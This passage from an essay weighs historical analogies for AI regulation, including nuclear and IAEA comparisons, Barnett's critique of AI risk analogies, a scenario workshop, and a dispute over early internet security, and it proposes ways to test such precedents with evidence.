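The scientists therefore had a strong reason to negotiate, which someone who studied only the Asilomar meeting would miss. The essay also points out that Cambridge became a centre of biotechnology after the ordinance. This suggests the rules did not drive the industry away, but a city with Harvard and MIT might have attracted it under almost any rules.

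Whether a procedure can work outside its original period is a factual question, and cases where one industry copied a procedure from another provide some evidence about it. A historian can explain why states created the IAEA in the 1950s without helping anyone write a law, because the two tasks have different purposes.

### Politicians and drafters

In May 2023 Sam Altman named the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate. According to the Bulletin, he has also suggested a version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed an equivalent of the IAEA. A senator will have some idea of what these bodies do, but would need a long explanation of a proposal to sample chip identifiers at random. Speakers may choose nuclear examples for this reason, but that is an inference, and they may simply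 think the examples are right.

A familiar comparison can also mislead the people it persuades. CISAC warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could encourage the "all-or-nothing thinking" behind some of the worst dangers of the arms race. Horowitz and Kahn worry that the nuclear comparison makes people expect too much from attempts to stop AI models spreading.

Someone drafting a reporting law has to decide who must report, to whom and within how many hours. Hatz suggests that the EU's AI Act and the national AI safety institutes may have created a demand for "actionable" guidance, which recent studies of domestic safety regulation try to meet. If so, this research has grown because officials need such guidance, and its growth is not evidence that its findings are more reliable.

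The two approaches serve different purposes, and one person can reasonably use a broad comparison in a speech and a narrow one in a bill. But the broad comparison may not persuade politicians. Researchers could test whether it does by giving different briefings to randomly chosen groups of legislative staff.

### People who distrust analogies of either kind

Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argues that people constantly mistake analogies for arguments, and often intend them as arguments. He mostly means comparisons of AI with aliens, animals or human evolution. One example compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but attack its keeper as an adult. Barnett asks why the animal shouldn't be a golden retriever. The choice of animal determines the conclusion. Either comparison can show that an outcome is possible,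 but not that it is likely.

Barnett accepts analogies that explain a concept or illustrate an idea. He also accepts comparisons that estimate how often something happens, provided the researcher looks for all the relevant cases instead of selecting those that suit the argument. Hardly any research on precedents for AI meets this standard. His objection weakens whole-technology analogies more, because they have fewer cases to count, although he doesn't discuss the two approaches.

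Another post, *analogy bank for ai safety*, refers readers to Barnett and illustrates the form of such arguments with cigarettes. The argument is that AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, so governments should regulate it as they regulate cigarettes. This depends on AI and cigarettes being similar enough in the relevant ways. Even if they are, we still don't know whether to copy the tax, the health warning or the age limit, each of which works differently.

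Barnett prefers detailed arguments about AI itself. This is good advice for predicting how a model will behave, but less helpful for designing institutions. An engineer could understand a model perfectly and still not know whether a company's staff would report their mistakes to an agency that can fine their employer. That depends on people, and we have decades of evidence about how pilots and doctors behave in similar situations.

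Bommasani and colleagues defend comparisons between cases if researchers use them carefully and alongside other evidence, such as simulations. They write that history "may rhyme but never repeats precisely". To make their own comparisons more rigorous, they focus on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome.

Lempert and colleagues think that history can make speculation more realistic and free people's imaginations, because the past shows how different the present could have seemed. Their workshop had 12 participants, including business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. It used backcasting, a method in which people start from a desirable future and work out how society could have got there. One group imagined a 2045 in which an AI tool lets billions of people vote directly on policy, and the other imagined ordinary humans living happily beside humans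 enhanced by AI.

Both groups spent much of the morning criticising these scenarios. Over lunch they heard the three histories, and in the afternoon they talked more broadly about institutions, regulation and investment. Lempert and colleagues cautiously credit the histories with the change, but the groups might have moved on anyway after a morning of criticism. The participants had also received a 30-page description of the histories before the workshop, so the histories may already have influenced the morning discussion.

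The histories did not produce agreement either. Some participants suggested that regulation had killed innovation in the railways, while others blamed the unions. Lempert and colleagues report that people from different professions were drawn to different lessons.

### Disputes that evidence could settle

Lempert and colleagues admit that they did not formally evaluate the effect of the histories, and suggest comparing workshops that use them with workshops that don't. This would take far more groups than the pilot had. Suppose that 50 per cent of groups broaden their discussion in the afternoon without any history, and 80 per cent do so with it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need roughly

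n = 7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.5)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 36

groups of each kind, where 7.85 is a constant set by those two percentages. With six people in a group, that is more than 400 participants. The result would show whether history broadens discussion, but not whether it leads to better policy.

The argument over the California report is partly about historical facts. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the United States missed a chance to secure the internet. The internet's early designers were building for a small, trusted community, and a 1976 article had already documented 339 computer crimes. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of connected machines within a day. Bommasani and colleagues say the internet's security flaws were entrenched by the time it became a commercial network.

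The Internet Governance Project's reviewer, under the heading "Really Bad History", replies that no such opportunity existed around 1975. The internet's protocol was still years away, the reviewer argues, and nobody could have known what the network would become. The reviewer also objects to the claim that researchers had identified the weaknesses "decades earlier", since the 1976 article appeared only 12 years before the worm and attributed the weaknesses mainly to operating systems. These objections are sound, but the final version of the California report kept the claim.

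But there may have been a later opportunity, between the worm in 1988 and the internet's commercial growth in the 1990s, when the weaknesses were public and the network was still fairly small. To learn whether governments had a real choice, historians could look at which repairs engineers proposed in those years, what they would have cost and who turned them down.

It would be harder to show what early controls would have led to. The reviewer thinks they would have protected the telephone companies and produced clumsy technology, and cites OSI, an official international networking standard that lost out to the internet's own standards. OSI is relevant evidence, but it is one case, and a security rule for an existing network is a smaller intervention than a rival standard.

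The reviewer also claims that regulators can anticipate a technology's effects by three or four years at most. Researchers could check this against old forecasts if they followed Barnett's advice and collected the failures as well as the successes.

Researchers could test their precedents on the new incident-reporting laws. Someone who reasons from aviation would expect AI companies to report more incidents if a state promised not to use the reports against them, while someone who reasons from the tobacco industry, which hid evidence that could cost it money, would expect the promise to make little difference. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so researchers still have time to write down their predictions.
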